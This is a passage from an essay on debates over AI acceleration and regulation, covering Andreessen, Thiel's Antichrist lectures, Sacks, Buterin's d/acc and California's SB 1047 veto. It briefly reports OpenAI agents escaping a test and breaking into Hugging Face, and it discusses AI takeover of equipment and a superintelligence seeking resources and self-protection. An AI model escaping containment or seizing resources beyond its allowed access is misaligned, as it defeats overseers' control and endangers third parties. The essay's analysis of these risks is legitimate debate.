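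He makes the charge of bad motives most directly when he writes that the captured people suffer from "ressentiment". The word is French for resentment, but he takes it from Friedrich Nietzsche, who gave it a more specific meaning in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). Nietzsche imagined people too weak to take revenge on those who dominate them. They take an imaginary revenge by changing their values, so that they see the strength they lack as evil and their own weakness as good. He compared them to lambs that can't stop birds of prey from eating them, and so decide that birds of prey are evil and that whoever is least like one is good.

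On this theory, critics of AI envy the people who build it, and call ambition reckless because they have none. That may be true of some critics, but it doesn't fit Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the research behind modern AI, won the highest prizes in their field, and now warn that AI could cause human extinction. Also, Nietzsche was explaining why people hold certain values, whereas the claim that a very capable AI might escape human control is a prediction. Bitterness might explain why someone likes a prediction, but it can't make the prediction false.

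Critics also can't rebut the diagnosis, because a bitter person might deny being bitter too. In his June essay, Andreessen complained that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis, but his account of their psychology doesn't offer one either.

Nietzsche thought that noble people begin by affirming themselves and give little thought to their enemies, while resentful people begin with an enemy and define themselves as its opposite. Andreessen spends most of the manifesto on what he is for. But he opens with a list of lies that unnamed people have told, and he ends his list of enemies with a long quotation from Nietzsche about the "Last Man", a future human who wants only comfort and safety. He comments, "We aspire to be… not that." This is an awkward enemy for Andreessen, because the Last Man lives a long life in a world without poverty, which is much of what the manifesto promises.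 Andreessen hopes that abundance will free people to pursue greater things, but Nietzsche feared that people would no longer want to pursue them.

Andreessen accuses people of falsehood, harm and bad motives, but calls only their ideas the enemy. The distinction is a decent one, but it is hard to maintain in politics, where the only ways to defeat an idea are to persuade, outvote or silence the people who hold it.

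### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who also blames regulation for technological stagnation, allows that his opponents may mean well but connects them with the Antichrist. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025 and lectured on the subject again in Rome in March 2026. He has also published two essays about it with Sam Wolfe.

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a tyrant who will pose as a saviour and rule the world shortly before Christ returns. Thiel treats him partly as a recurring historical type, and in an interview with the Hoover Institution he named Nero and perhaps Napoleon as earlier examples. In San Francisco he said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, according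 to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025). He called such people "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that in Thiel's view they serve without knowing it.

Thiel has never set the argument out in steps, but his lectures, essays and interviews suggest these:

1. Modern technology could destroy the world. Thiel accepts this, and in another interview with the Hoover Institution he compared nuclear weapons to the fire and brimstone of the Bible.
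2. People who fear such a catastrophe will want an authority that can prevent it everywhere, and only a world government could do that.
3. A world government would become a tyranny and stop technological progress. Nobody could escape from it to another country, and no other country could defeat it.
4. This tyranny is a greater danger than the catastrophe, or at least one that people neglect far more.
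5. So people who keep warning of catastrophe are helping the tyranny to arrive, even if they don't intend to.

Thiel and Wolfe develop the link between fear and world government in *Voyages to the End of the World*, which the religious magazine First Things published in November 2025. Most of their evidence is fiction. In the comic *Watchmen* (1986–87), a billionaire fakes an alien attack that kills millions in New York, and the frightened Americans and Soviets set up a world government. In the Japanese comic *One Piece*, a world government has ruled for eight hundred years and suppresses the study of an earlier, more advanced age. Their best historical example is the 1946 film *One World or None?*, which urged worldwide control of atomic energy. They also quote the physicist Robert Oppenheimer agreeing that there could be no permanent peace without world government. Thiel and Wolfe want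 Christians to reject the choice between "Antichrist or Armageddon" and hope for new technologies and miracles. They mention AI only in passing and don't name any of its critics.

Thiel and Wolfe's second essay for the magazine, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), is about Pope Benedict XVI, who they think suspected that a fellow theologian, Hans Küng, was the Antichrist or at least very like him. Küng wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethics for the sake of peace. The Antichrist in a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov also promises peace, and he holds an honorary degree from Tübingen, where Küng taught. The essay mentions AI once, in a list of things that young people fear, and doesn't discuss regulating it. Lichtenberg reads the essay as a portrait of the people who want to regulate technology, but that portrait comes from Thiel's lectures.

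This reasoning can identify almost anyone as the Antichrist. Jesus also blessed the peacemakers, and Küng, who died in 2021, never ruled anything. Thiel and Wolfe remark that "everybody who thinks about the Antichrist for long enough identifies a specific candidate". Their earlier essay lists past candidates, including several popes, Peter the Great, Napoleon and Franklin Roosevelt. None of them brought about the end of the world, which is a good reason to distrust the next identification.

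### The danger of a world government

The best part of Thiel's argument doesn't depend on the Bible. In 1795 Immanuel Kant, who wanted lasting peace, warned that a single world state would be a "soulless despotism". An international body that could stop every country from building dangerous AI would need to inspect data centres everywhere and force unwilling governments to obey. Yudkowsky himself wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that countries enforcing a ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. Officials with such powers might use them for other purposes, and if they kept the most capable AI for themselves, they might become impossible to remove.

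Joe Lonsdale, Thiel's friend and co-founder at the data-analysis company Palantir, defends this part of the argument in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. He treats the biblical language as a model for thinking about real dangers, and warns against trying to protect freedom "by surrendering it to a global sovereign". He also argues that readers should keep an open mind because Thiel was right about Facebook and Donald Trump before other people were. That is a weak reason, since skill at picking companies and candidates may not carry over to predictions about the end of the world.

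The argument deserves an answer as a warning about harm. But it supports only weighing one danger against another, not Thiel's conclusion about legionnaires, because people can disagree about how likely or how bad these dangers are without either side serving the Antichrist. Suppose a treaty on AI would cut the risk of human extinction from 10 percent to 5, but create a 2 percent risk of permanent world tyranny. The treaty would be worth having unless tyranny is more than two and a half times as bad as extinction. With an 8 percent risk of tyranny, the treaty would be a mistake if tyranny is more than five-eighths as bad as extinction.

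Many people who worry about existential risk already count a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow as one such risk. In 2019 Bostrom argued that the world might need far more surveillance and stronger global governance to survive some future technologies, but he acknowledged that both measures could make a lasting tyranny more likely. Thiel also fears such a tyranny, even if he and Bostrom disagree about how to respond to it.

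It is also doubtful that fear would lead to world government. The fear of nuclear war after 1945 was at least as strong as the fear of AI today, and it led famous people to demand a world government. Governments instead remained rivals and made treaties that limited tests and weapons and allowed some inspections. This is the best available evidence of how fear of a technology affects world politics, and it counts against Thiel's second premise.

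Racing to build superintelligence could also lead quickly to a world government, if the first country or company to succeed could overpower everyone else. Lonsdale comes close to conceding this. He explains that Thiel takes the idea of the "katechon", a force that holds back the Antichrist, from the New Testament, and thinks the katechon can itself become the Antichrist. Lonsdale's example is the United States, if it came to run a uniform world order. In a 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that an Antichrist might well use the surveillance and military technology Thiel invests in. Thiel replied that he didn't think that was what he was doing. Thunberg and Yudkowsky could say the same, but it wouldn't answer Thiel's charge that they serve the Antichrist without knowing it.

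Yudkowsky's writings contradict the claim that he wants to stop all science. He has long been enthusiastic about most technology, and in the Time article he said he might exempt AI that worked only on biology. Gizmodo points out that Thiel used to fund him. Thunberg told the US Congress in 2019 to "unite behind the science".

Thiel has also had religious critics. He reports that a priest who hadn't attended his first lecture in Rome publicly wondered afterward whether Thiel should burn at the stake for a political "heresy against the liberal consensus". Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian Catholic theologian who has studied the katechon since the early 1990s, gave a more useful reply to Thiel's earlier lectures. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, Palaver (2025) credits Thiel with seeing that the katechon can become the Antichrist, but thinks he still expects too much from political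 power. Palaver sees a force that restrains evil as a human institution that uses some violence to prevent more, so he thinks Christians should never treat it as holy. He worries more about rival empires than about a world state, and recommends that nations cooperate but remain distinct, an arrangement Pope Francis compared to the many faces of a polyhedron. Kant similarly proposed a federation of free countries as the alternative to a despotic world state.

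Thiel calls "peace and safety" the slogan of the Antichrist, taking the phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Paul wrote that sudden destruction will come upon people while they are saying "peace and safety", and the usual reading is that he was warning against complacency. On that reading, the verse fits people who call the fear of AI a panic better than people who have that fear.

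### Sacks and the "fear-mongering playbook"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, thinks that fear of AI is exaggerated and that people are spreading it on purpose. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wealthy donors had financed with $1 billion.

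Sacks returned to the subject after Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and its competitors of acting irresponsibly (Huamani, 2026). Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). On 16 September he said that "we've seen this playbook, this fear-mongering playbook, over and over again" (Rozen, 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'*).

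A few donors have given large sums for work on existential risk from AI. Roytburg reports that the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to them, most of it from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Weiss-Blatt also found hundreds of organisations that use similar language, and concluded that they form a movement run from the top. This is a fair objection to describing the organisations as a spontaneous popular uprising.

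But rich people who sincerely believed that AI might kill everyone would also spend heavily to prevent it, and the people they paid would also sound alike. To show that there is a dishonest campaign, Sacks would need evidence that the people spreading the fear don't share it, and he has produced none comparable to the evidence against the tobacco industry. In 1969 a cigarette company executive wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product", and other documents showed that companies had denied dangers they knew about.

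He did offer one test of his theory, a survey in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought AI products did more good than harm. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But in the same survey the figure was 36 percent in the Netherlands, 40 percent in Canada and 80 percent in Indonesia, and American donors' spending does not easily explain why the Dutch were slightly more pessimistic than Americans. A more likely explanation is that people in countries that have recently grown fast expect more from new technology. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the donors talk about.

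Coxon's resignation also fits the theory badly. If Anthropic wanted to frighten the public into supporting rules that would protect it from competitors, an employee accusing it of behaving irresponsibly would be an odd way to begin. An advocacy group might have helped him with the timing. But one of his reasons, according to Rozen, was that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and anyone can ask them whether they believe this.

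Sacks also makes arguments that don't depend on anyone's motives. He told the same audience in September that new regulation is unnecessary because developers should be liable if their products cause harm. A month earlier he had objected that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences, which Americans associate with long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Evidence from other industries can help settle their disagreement over whether licensing AI would do more harm than good.

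### What a bad motive proves

Motives do matter when people have to take someone's word for something. Suppose that 10 percent of old bridges are unsafe, and that an independent engineer warns about 90 percent of the unsafe ones and, by mistake, 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 bridges, she will give 90 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, so a bridge she warns about has a 50 percent chance of being unsafe. If she instead owned all the ferries and would warn about every bridge, people would learn nothing from her warning, and the chance that the bridge was unsafe would still be 10 percent.

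Finding out that a witness has a bad motive cancels her testimony, but it isn't evidence for the opposite. If people discovered that every donor and researcher who warns about AI was dishonest, they should believe whatever they would have believed without the warnings. They would still have other evidence, such as the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. If an engineer who warns of a danger publishes her calculations, her motives matter even less, because another engineer can check them.

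Sacks and Andreessen both invest in technology companies, so if a financial interest refuted an argument, it would refute theirs too.

### Friend and enemy

In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), the German jurist Carl Schmitt argued that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, much as morality rests on the distinction between good and evil. He defined an enemy as a group so different that one's own side might have to fight it, in a conflict that no general rule or neutral judge could settle. The group need not be wicked. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933 and in 1934 defended Hitler's killing of his rivals. Many people who reject his politics still find the theory useful for understanding how politics turns violent.

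Thiel has studied Schmitt for years. His 2024 interview with Conversations with Tyler, *Political Theology*, takes its title from a phrase Schmitt made famous. Palaver notes that Schmitt also brought the katechon into modern political debate. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, Thiel and Wolfe cite Schmitt's doubt that humanity could unite politically, "because it has no enemy, at least not on this planet".

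Andreessen's enemies are ideas, so they are not enemies in Schmitt's sense, but Schmitt's definition helps to explain why the word does damage. People who think their opponents are mistaken can hope that evidence or a fair judge will settle the dispute. Once they see those opponents as the enemy, they stop looking for a judge and ask only who is on which side.

An accelerationist and an advocate of restraint who each think the other is mistaken can both support a law that requires AI companies to report serious accidents, because each expects the reports to prove him right. But if the accelerationist sees the other side as an enemy, he will expect them to use every report against him and to treat the law as a first step towards a ban. He will then oppose the law even if he thinks it would do some good by itself. His suspicion is sometimes reasonable, since some advocates of restraint do want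 to go much further. He could protect himself by asking for an expiry date, but he is unlikely to try if he regards any agreement as surrender.

In Schmitt's account, enemies can make peace after a war because neither has to think the other evil. He warned that people who claim to fight for humanity will treat their enemies as less than human. It is harder to make peace with the Antichrist than with any enemy Schmitt described. Lichtenberg objects that if regulators are the Antichrist's legionnaires, nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith. This objection is a little too strong, because Thiel thinks regulators are naive, and naive people can change their minds. But in his account, they can contribute only by coming to agree with him.

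### Cults and fascists

Critics of accelerationists often argue the same way. Lichtenberg finds it too convenient that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might constrain his investments. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) suggests that Thiel's lectures came when investors were anxious about an AI bubble. Both points may be correct, but they have the same weakness as Sacks's remarks about donors, because a convenient belief can be true. Lichtenberg acknowledges that Thiel has thought about these questions for a long time and may be sincere.

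The Nerd Reich's *Inside Peter Thiel's Secret Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes Thiel's message as "a fusion of Nazi political theory and scripture". Thiel does draw on Schmitt, who was a Nazi. But Kant also feared a world state, so showing where Thiel got that fear doesn't refute it. Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* makes a similar complaint about critics who search the books of René Girard, the French thinker who influenced Thiel most, for something to discredit him.

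Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, makes most of these accusations. She says an "AI cult" has taken over the technology industry, calls its members "kooks" who are now in power, and joins others in describing their worldview as "technofascism". Her main reason for discussing their beliefs is a good one: the public should know if people who control trillions of dollars want machines to succeed humanity, because that may help predict what those people will do. Verdon and some other supporters of e/acc openly say they would welcome such successors.

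The word "cult" adds little to this. Andreessen used it in June 2023 for people who fear that AI will kill everyone, and Maréchal uses it for people eager to build it. She also recommends a theory by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who group together seven movements, including effective altruism and rationalism, the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky. So Maréchal's account places Yudkowsky, whom Thiel considers a forerunner of the Antichrist because he wants to stop AI, in the same family of beliefs as the billionaires racing to build it. Yudkowsky and the billionaires share some assumptions, mainly that AI will become extremely powerful. But grouping them together hides their disagreement about whether anyone should build it, just as Andreessen's list of enemies hides the differences among his critics.

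The charge of fascism has some basis in Andreessen's manifesto. Marinetti, whom Andreessen paraphrases and lists as a patron saint, glorified war in his Futurist manifesto of 1909 and helped write the programme of Mussolini's movement in 1919. The passage Andreessen adapts praises struggle and aggression, a strange choice for someone who says his movement is neither left-wing nor right-wing.

But fascists wanted a dictatorship, put the nation above the individual and used violence against their opponents. Andreessen writes in favour of liberal democracy, free speech and individualism, and says that technology is open to people of every race and religion. His list of saints also includes Friedrich Hayek, who wrote *The Road to Serfdom* partly against fascism. Marinetti's place on the list doesn't make the manifesto fascist, though a reader can reasonably object to it. Some people use "technofascism"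 to describe what technology billionaires do rather than what Andreessen wrote. Maréchal, for instance, accuses Elon Musk of trying to buy elections. That accusation is serious even without the label, and investigators can check it.

Maréchal and Thiel both fear power that people can't take back, though neither would probably admit how much they have in common. She fears that a few billionaires will use AI to rule without anyone's consent, and he fears a world government that nobody can escape. They could both support limits on what any company or government may do with the most capable AI, but they are unlikely to work together on them while her allies call him a fascist and he calls people like Yudkowsky servants of the Antichrist.

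## Techno-optimists who would choose which technologies to speed up

Some techno-optimists agree with Andreessen about growth but still want to hold a few technologies back. The best known is Vitalik Buterin, whose essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) answered Andreessen's manifesto six weeks after it appeared. The essay pleased people who agree on little else. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin in 2024 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thought it might be the only thing that Andreessen and a popular social media account warning of AI catastrophe had both shared approvingly.

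### Speed and direction

Buterin draws three pictures of a person on a road. In the accelerationist picture, a bear is chasing the person and a sunny castle lies ahead, so he should run. In the anti-technology picture, the sunny castle is behind the person and a dark one lies ahead. In Buterin's own picture, a bear is again chasing the person, but the road forks and each branch leads to a different castle.

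He takes the danger of moving too slowly seriously. Over the past century, better food, sanitation and medicine raised life expectancy so much that even the world wars look like dips in a rising line. He thinks the FDA approves drugs too slowly, and that delaying technology in general by a decade would do enormous harm. But he denies that progress corrects itself. New technology often solves problems that older technology caused, as with smog and the ozone layer, because people set out to solve them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and decades of worry about the climate led people to fund much of the research behind cheap solar panels. This is a fair correction to Andreessen, although competition between solar companies also did a lot to lower prices.

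Buterin doubts that AI is just another technology like the printing press or the telephone. He thinks a better comparison may be the arrival of humans among the apes, because AI is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. Whatever such a mind wanted, it would probably find it useful to gather resources and protect itself, and people might get in the way of both. He put the chance of an outcome like extinction at about 10 percent in 2023 and 8 or 9 percent in 2024. A kind superintelligence doesn't comfort him much either. When he asked people which fictional future with superintelligent AI they would like to live in, most chose Iain Banks's Culture novels, where benevolent machines make the important decisions and, he thinks, the humans are close to being pets.

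Buterin is just as afraid of people who control AI. Dictators have always needed soldiers and informers, who sometimes refuse to obey. If software does the watching and robots do the fighting, a handful of people could rule a country without them. So he distrusts plans to give advanced AI to one trusted institution. In nine polls of his social media followers, most respondents preferred delaying such AI by ten years to letting any single group have it ten years early. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are likely to dislike central authority.

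### Four kinds of defence

Buterin calls his programme d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. He connects these words by arguing that where attack is easy, people need a powerful protector who may end up ruling them, while easy defence lets them stay free. Switzerland kept its very local form of democracy partly because armies have trouble crossing mountains. Mountains have also sheltered plenty of warlords, so ease of defence can't keep people free by itself, but it probably helps.

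He divides defence into four areas. One is physical defence, which includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply lines break. His example is the satellite service Starlink, which kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded. But Starlink is not decentralized, since in 2022 Elon Musk was able to refuse a Ukrainian request to extend the service to Crimea for an attack.

For biological defence, he strongly emphasises clean indoor air, because filters and ventilation work against a virus nobody has identified yet. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and cleaner air prevents half of those infections, the number falls to 1.5. If masks then prevent 40 percent of the rest, it falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out without a lockdown.

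Cyber defence deals with attacks that everyone recognises as attacks, such as theft from an online account. One of his favourite tools is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. A person could prove to a website that she holds a valid passport without showing whose it is, so the site could keep out fake accounts without collecting names.

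Information defence covers cases where people disagree about who the attacker is, as with misinformation. Buterin admires Community Notes, a system on the social network X that adds corrections to posts without an official deciding what is true. It attaches a correction only if users who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

### Liability and an emergency brake

The criticism Buterin found most persuasive came from people worried about AI safety. They told him that superintelligence might be only six years away, which is too soon to build the defensive technologies he proposed, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous ones. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he asks what regulation he would support if they were right.

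He starts with liability because courts can apply it to whatever form AI takes. Rules written around today's technology go out of date. California's vetoed bill SB 1047, for example, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a very good model and put the cost of its training run at about $6 million.

Buterin would hold users liable, since they decide what an AI does, and also the companies that run or build it, since a user may have no money. His most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of computers and laboratories liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give every hospital and web host a strong reason to improve its security, but it would also punish victims. Hugging Face, for example, could have faced a ruinous lawsuit if OpenAI's agents had gone on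 to cause a catastrophe with its machines.

If liability proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, but not home computers, would need a secure component that let them run only with three signatures a week from major international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't stop one country's machines and leave another's running.

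This design partly addresses Thiel's fear of a world government, because officials who can only stop everybody at once have less power than officials who can choose whom to stop. They would still have a great deal of power, since any one of the three bodies could halt, or threaten to halt, the data centres that banks and hospitals had come to rely on. The brake would also be useless unless most large data centres already had the special chips, so the United States and China would have to agree on it before the emergency.

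The time gained from the brake would depend on how fast methods improved. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given result to a third every year, they would make up for a 90 percent reduction in available computing in about two years and a 99 percent reduction in about four. Buterin regards both liability and the brake as temporary, because he expects that within five years a laptop will do what only a supercomputer can do now.

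### Telling defence from attack

Buterin acknowledges that d/acc resembles an older idea, differential technological development, which Nick Bostrom named in 2002. Bostrom thought bans on profitable technologies would not fully hold, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He advised slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For instance, it is better to have a vaccine before anyone can make the virus.

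Both proposals depend on somebody knowing in advance which technologies to speed up. Bostrom's own list suggests how hard that is. Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early because it would help to control nanotechnology. The 2002 paper also recommended surveillance, which Buterin considers one of the main dangers.

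Nielsen collects other cases on which well-informed people disagree. A shield against nuclear missiles defends a country but also lets it attack without fearing retaliation. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, which is why Buterin favours them, but they might also let a company influence what people think. Even fire-resistant building materials, one of the examples Nielsen considers clear, have included asbestos, which causes cancer. He doesn't abandon the idea, but he wants independent people to reassess each technology regularly.

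AI that finds flaws in software is a hard case, because attackers and defenders both want to find them. Imagine a program with 100 flaws and an AI that finds 90 of them. If the developer repairs those 90 before release, an attacker who runs the same AI may find only the flaws that have already been fixed. But if chance decides which flaws each search finds, the attacker will find about nine of the remaining ten, and one may be enough. If the developer searches three times and repairs what each search finds, an average of 0.1 flaws will remain, and the attacker will usually find nothing. So the AI favours defenders who get it first and can afford to keep searching.

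Software already in use is harder to protect. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows that America's National Security Agency had known about and exploited. Two months later the WannaCry attack hit machines whose owners hadn't installed the patch, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. If hospitals install patches after 30 days, they are safe from an attacker who needs 40 days to work out an attack, but one who can do it in a day with AI has 29 days to strike.

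Nobody could classify this AI as defensive or offensive by examining it. But people can predict what would make it more useful for defence, such as giving developers access some months before everyone else and helping hospitals install software fixes faster. Early access conflicts with Buterin's wish to disperse power, because somebody has to choose who gets it, and small companies may be left out. He also recommends formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. This is easier to classify as defensive, because a proof that a particular kind of attack is impossible is of little use to an attacker.

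### Safety as a part of progress

In 2019 Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new field of "progress studies" to investigate why progress happens and how to get more of it. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress, is one of the field's leading writers. In a draft essay, *Towards a philosophy of safety*, he observes that technology has protected people from famine and disease but has also brought car crashes and radiation, and that AI or genetic engineering may threaten humanity's existence. He calls such risks "the best argument against a naive or heedless approach to progress".

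Crawford treats safety as a part of progress, and the history of American railways supports him. Brakemen used to run along the roofs of moving trains to set the brakes by hand, and many fell to their deaths. George Westinghouse's air brake, patented in 1869, let the driver brake the whole train from the engine. It saved lives and made longer, faster trains practical. Yet many freight companies were slow to pay for it, and in 1893 Congress required it by law. A person who wants more progress can consistently support a law like that.

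In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, a conversation with Crawford, Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, says that this movement and effective altruism are both very interested in how people can steer technology. Crawford discussed slowing particular technologies on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, as well as insurance, subsidies and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report faults. An insurer that had to pay for AI accidents would want to inspect a company's precautions before covering it. Insurance could work well for ordinary accidents, but not for catastrophes too large to insure.

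### Institutions and resilience

A faster technology doesn't help anyone until hospitals, courts and companies can use it. This is the central point of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November with the announcement of a new research organisation. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by what AI can do.

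They think most people see only half of this. Heads of AI companies who predict a century of progress in a few years overlook the obstacles, and so do critics who rely mainly on slowing AI's development. Others understand the obstacles well but want to preserve them, and resist driverless cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

In medicine, for example, enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about trials and ask how to make them faster, such as by doing some testing in computer simulations. If a drug takes one year to discover and nine to test, an AI that discovers it instantly saves one year, while a reform that shortens testing by a third saves three. Accelerationists who want to save lives should find such reforms attractive.

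In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend only on making the models well behaved or keeping them away from criminals. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected protection. In practice this overlaps a good deal with Buterin's defences, but their reasoning differs. They argue against treating AI as something like a separate species, while Buterin's case for special caution begins with almost exactly that comparison.

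The disagreement depends partly on whether AI will soon be able to improve itself without much human help. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check, as in much of mathematics, and its performance on open-ended work. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is sensible because institutions that need ten years to reform will be too late if the gap closes in two.

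In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) are gloomier about institutions. They argue that harmful uses of a new technology are easier to find than good ones, and that society can no longer consistently absorb the shock. The point about harmful uses is plausible, since breaking things is easier than building them. The claim of decline is harder to believe, since earlier institutions were also slow to act on leaded petrol and asbestos.

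### Does choosing a direction require a planner?

Accelerationists can object that choosing which technologies to speed up would need a central planner, who, as Hayek argued, can never know enough. For example, a planner who followed Bostrom's list in 2002 would have sped up superintelligence. Companies would also lobby to have their products classed as defensive.

Buterin shares some of this distrust. He thinks central planning gives control to people who may abuse it, and suits present conditions better than future ones. He would rather change what thousands of independent people have reason to build. One method he has helped to develop is quadratic funding, in which a sponsor tops up small donations by a fixed formula:

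project's total = (sum of the square roots of the donations)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100, and the project gets the square of that, $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 and the sponsor pays nothing. The number of supporters therefore matters much more than their wealth, and no official picks the winners. In practice the sponsor has a limited budget and scales the payments down. Buterin admits that the method can become a popularity contest, in which dull but essential software gets little.

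The method also has a more basic limitation. Buterin remarks in *My techno-optimism* that a completely neutral version would fund both sides of a war. He once proposed letting people spend money to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. So a method like this can speed up useful technologies without a planner, but it is poor at slowing dangerous ones, because slowing them requires a decision that somebody enforces. The accelerationists' objection is much stronger against the part of d/acc that would slow technologies down.

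It is fairly weak against the rest, because somebody is always choosing a direction. Governments do so when they fund research and buy weapons, and investors do so when they back companies. Markets also pay too little for protection. Nielsen complains that d/acc doesn't explain how to make safety profitable, and notes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. One solution is to pay for results. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumonia vaccines for poor countries. The donors had to choose a disease, but they could leave companies to work out how to make the vaccines.

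### Can defence keep up?

People who fear superintelligence object that d/acc is far too weak. Smog and the ozone hole developed over decades, so people had time to notice and respond. An AI much more capable than the people who designed d/acc's air filters and secure software would look for an attack they hadn't considered, and there might be no survivors to build a better defence.

Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours why a small lead could become decisive. If two AIs' capabilities grow at the same steady rate, one that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. But AIs that help to improve themselves might grow faster as they become more capable. In the simplest version, the proportional growth rate equals capability, x, so dx/dt = x², with time in years. Two AIs that start at 1.1 and 1 reach 110 and 10 after 0.9 years, so the leader is then eleven times as capable. A defender who started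 slightly ahead would gain the same advantage, but would then have the concentrated power that d/acc is meant to prevent.

Nielsen raises a different possibility, which he calls "recipes for ruin": methods of destroying civilisation that would be easy to carry out once known. Nobody knows whether any exist. If none do, he thinks d/acc is very sensible. If some do, the only protection may be not to discover them, and a programme for building things faster offers no way of doing that.

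Buterin concedes that people using ordinary tools could not compete with a superintelligence. He hopes that in the long run people will merge with the machines, through brain implants and perhaps later by copying their minds onto computers. Nielsen doubts that this would leave most people in control, because hardly anyone can modify the technology they already depend on, even when its code is public. Neuroscience would also have to advance at least as fast as AI, and it shows no sign of doing so.

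The defences are worth building anyway, because people will misuse weaker AI long before anyone faces a superintelligence, and clean air also prevents flu. But if superintelligence is only a few years away, the defences will not be ready in time without a slowdown like the one Buterin proposes.

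## The argument in American politics, 2023 to 2026

Any deliberate slowdown of AI needs a government willing to enforce it. On 30 October 2023, two weeks after Andreessen published his manifesto, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government. Andreessen and Horowitz backed Donald Trump, who promised to repeal the order. Trump won and repealed it, but less than seventeen months later his administration forced Anthropic to take its two most advanced models off the market.

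### The veto of SB 1047

The first big fight was in California, where the legislature passed the safety bill SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of them that another company had spent $10 million or more modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to switch off any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or for an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

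Andreessen Horowitz and its allies relied mainly on the manifesto's second premise, that governments steer technology badly. They said the bill would crush start-ups and open-source developers. Much larger companies also fought it, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

Governor Gavin Newsom gave accelerationists the veto they wanted on 29 September, but mostly for a different reason. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he mentioned the cost to innovation, but his main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That is a reason to regulate more models, not fewer. A year later Newsom signed the milder SB 53.

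### Two investors choose a candidate

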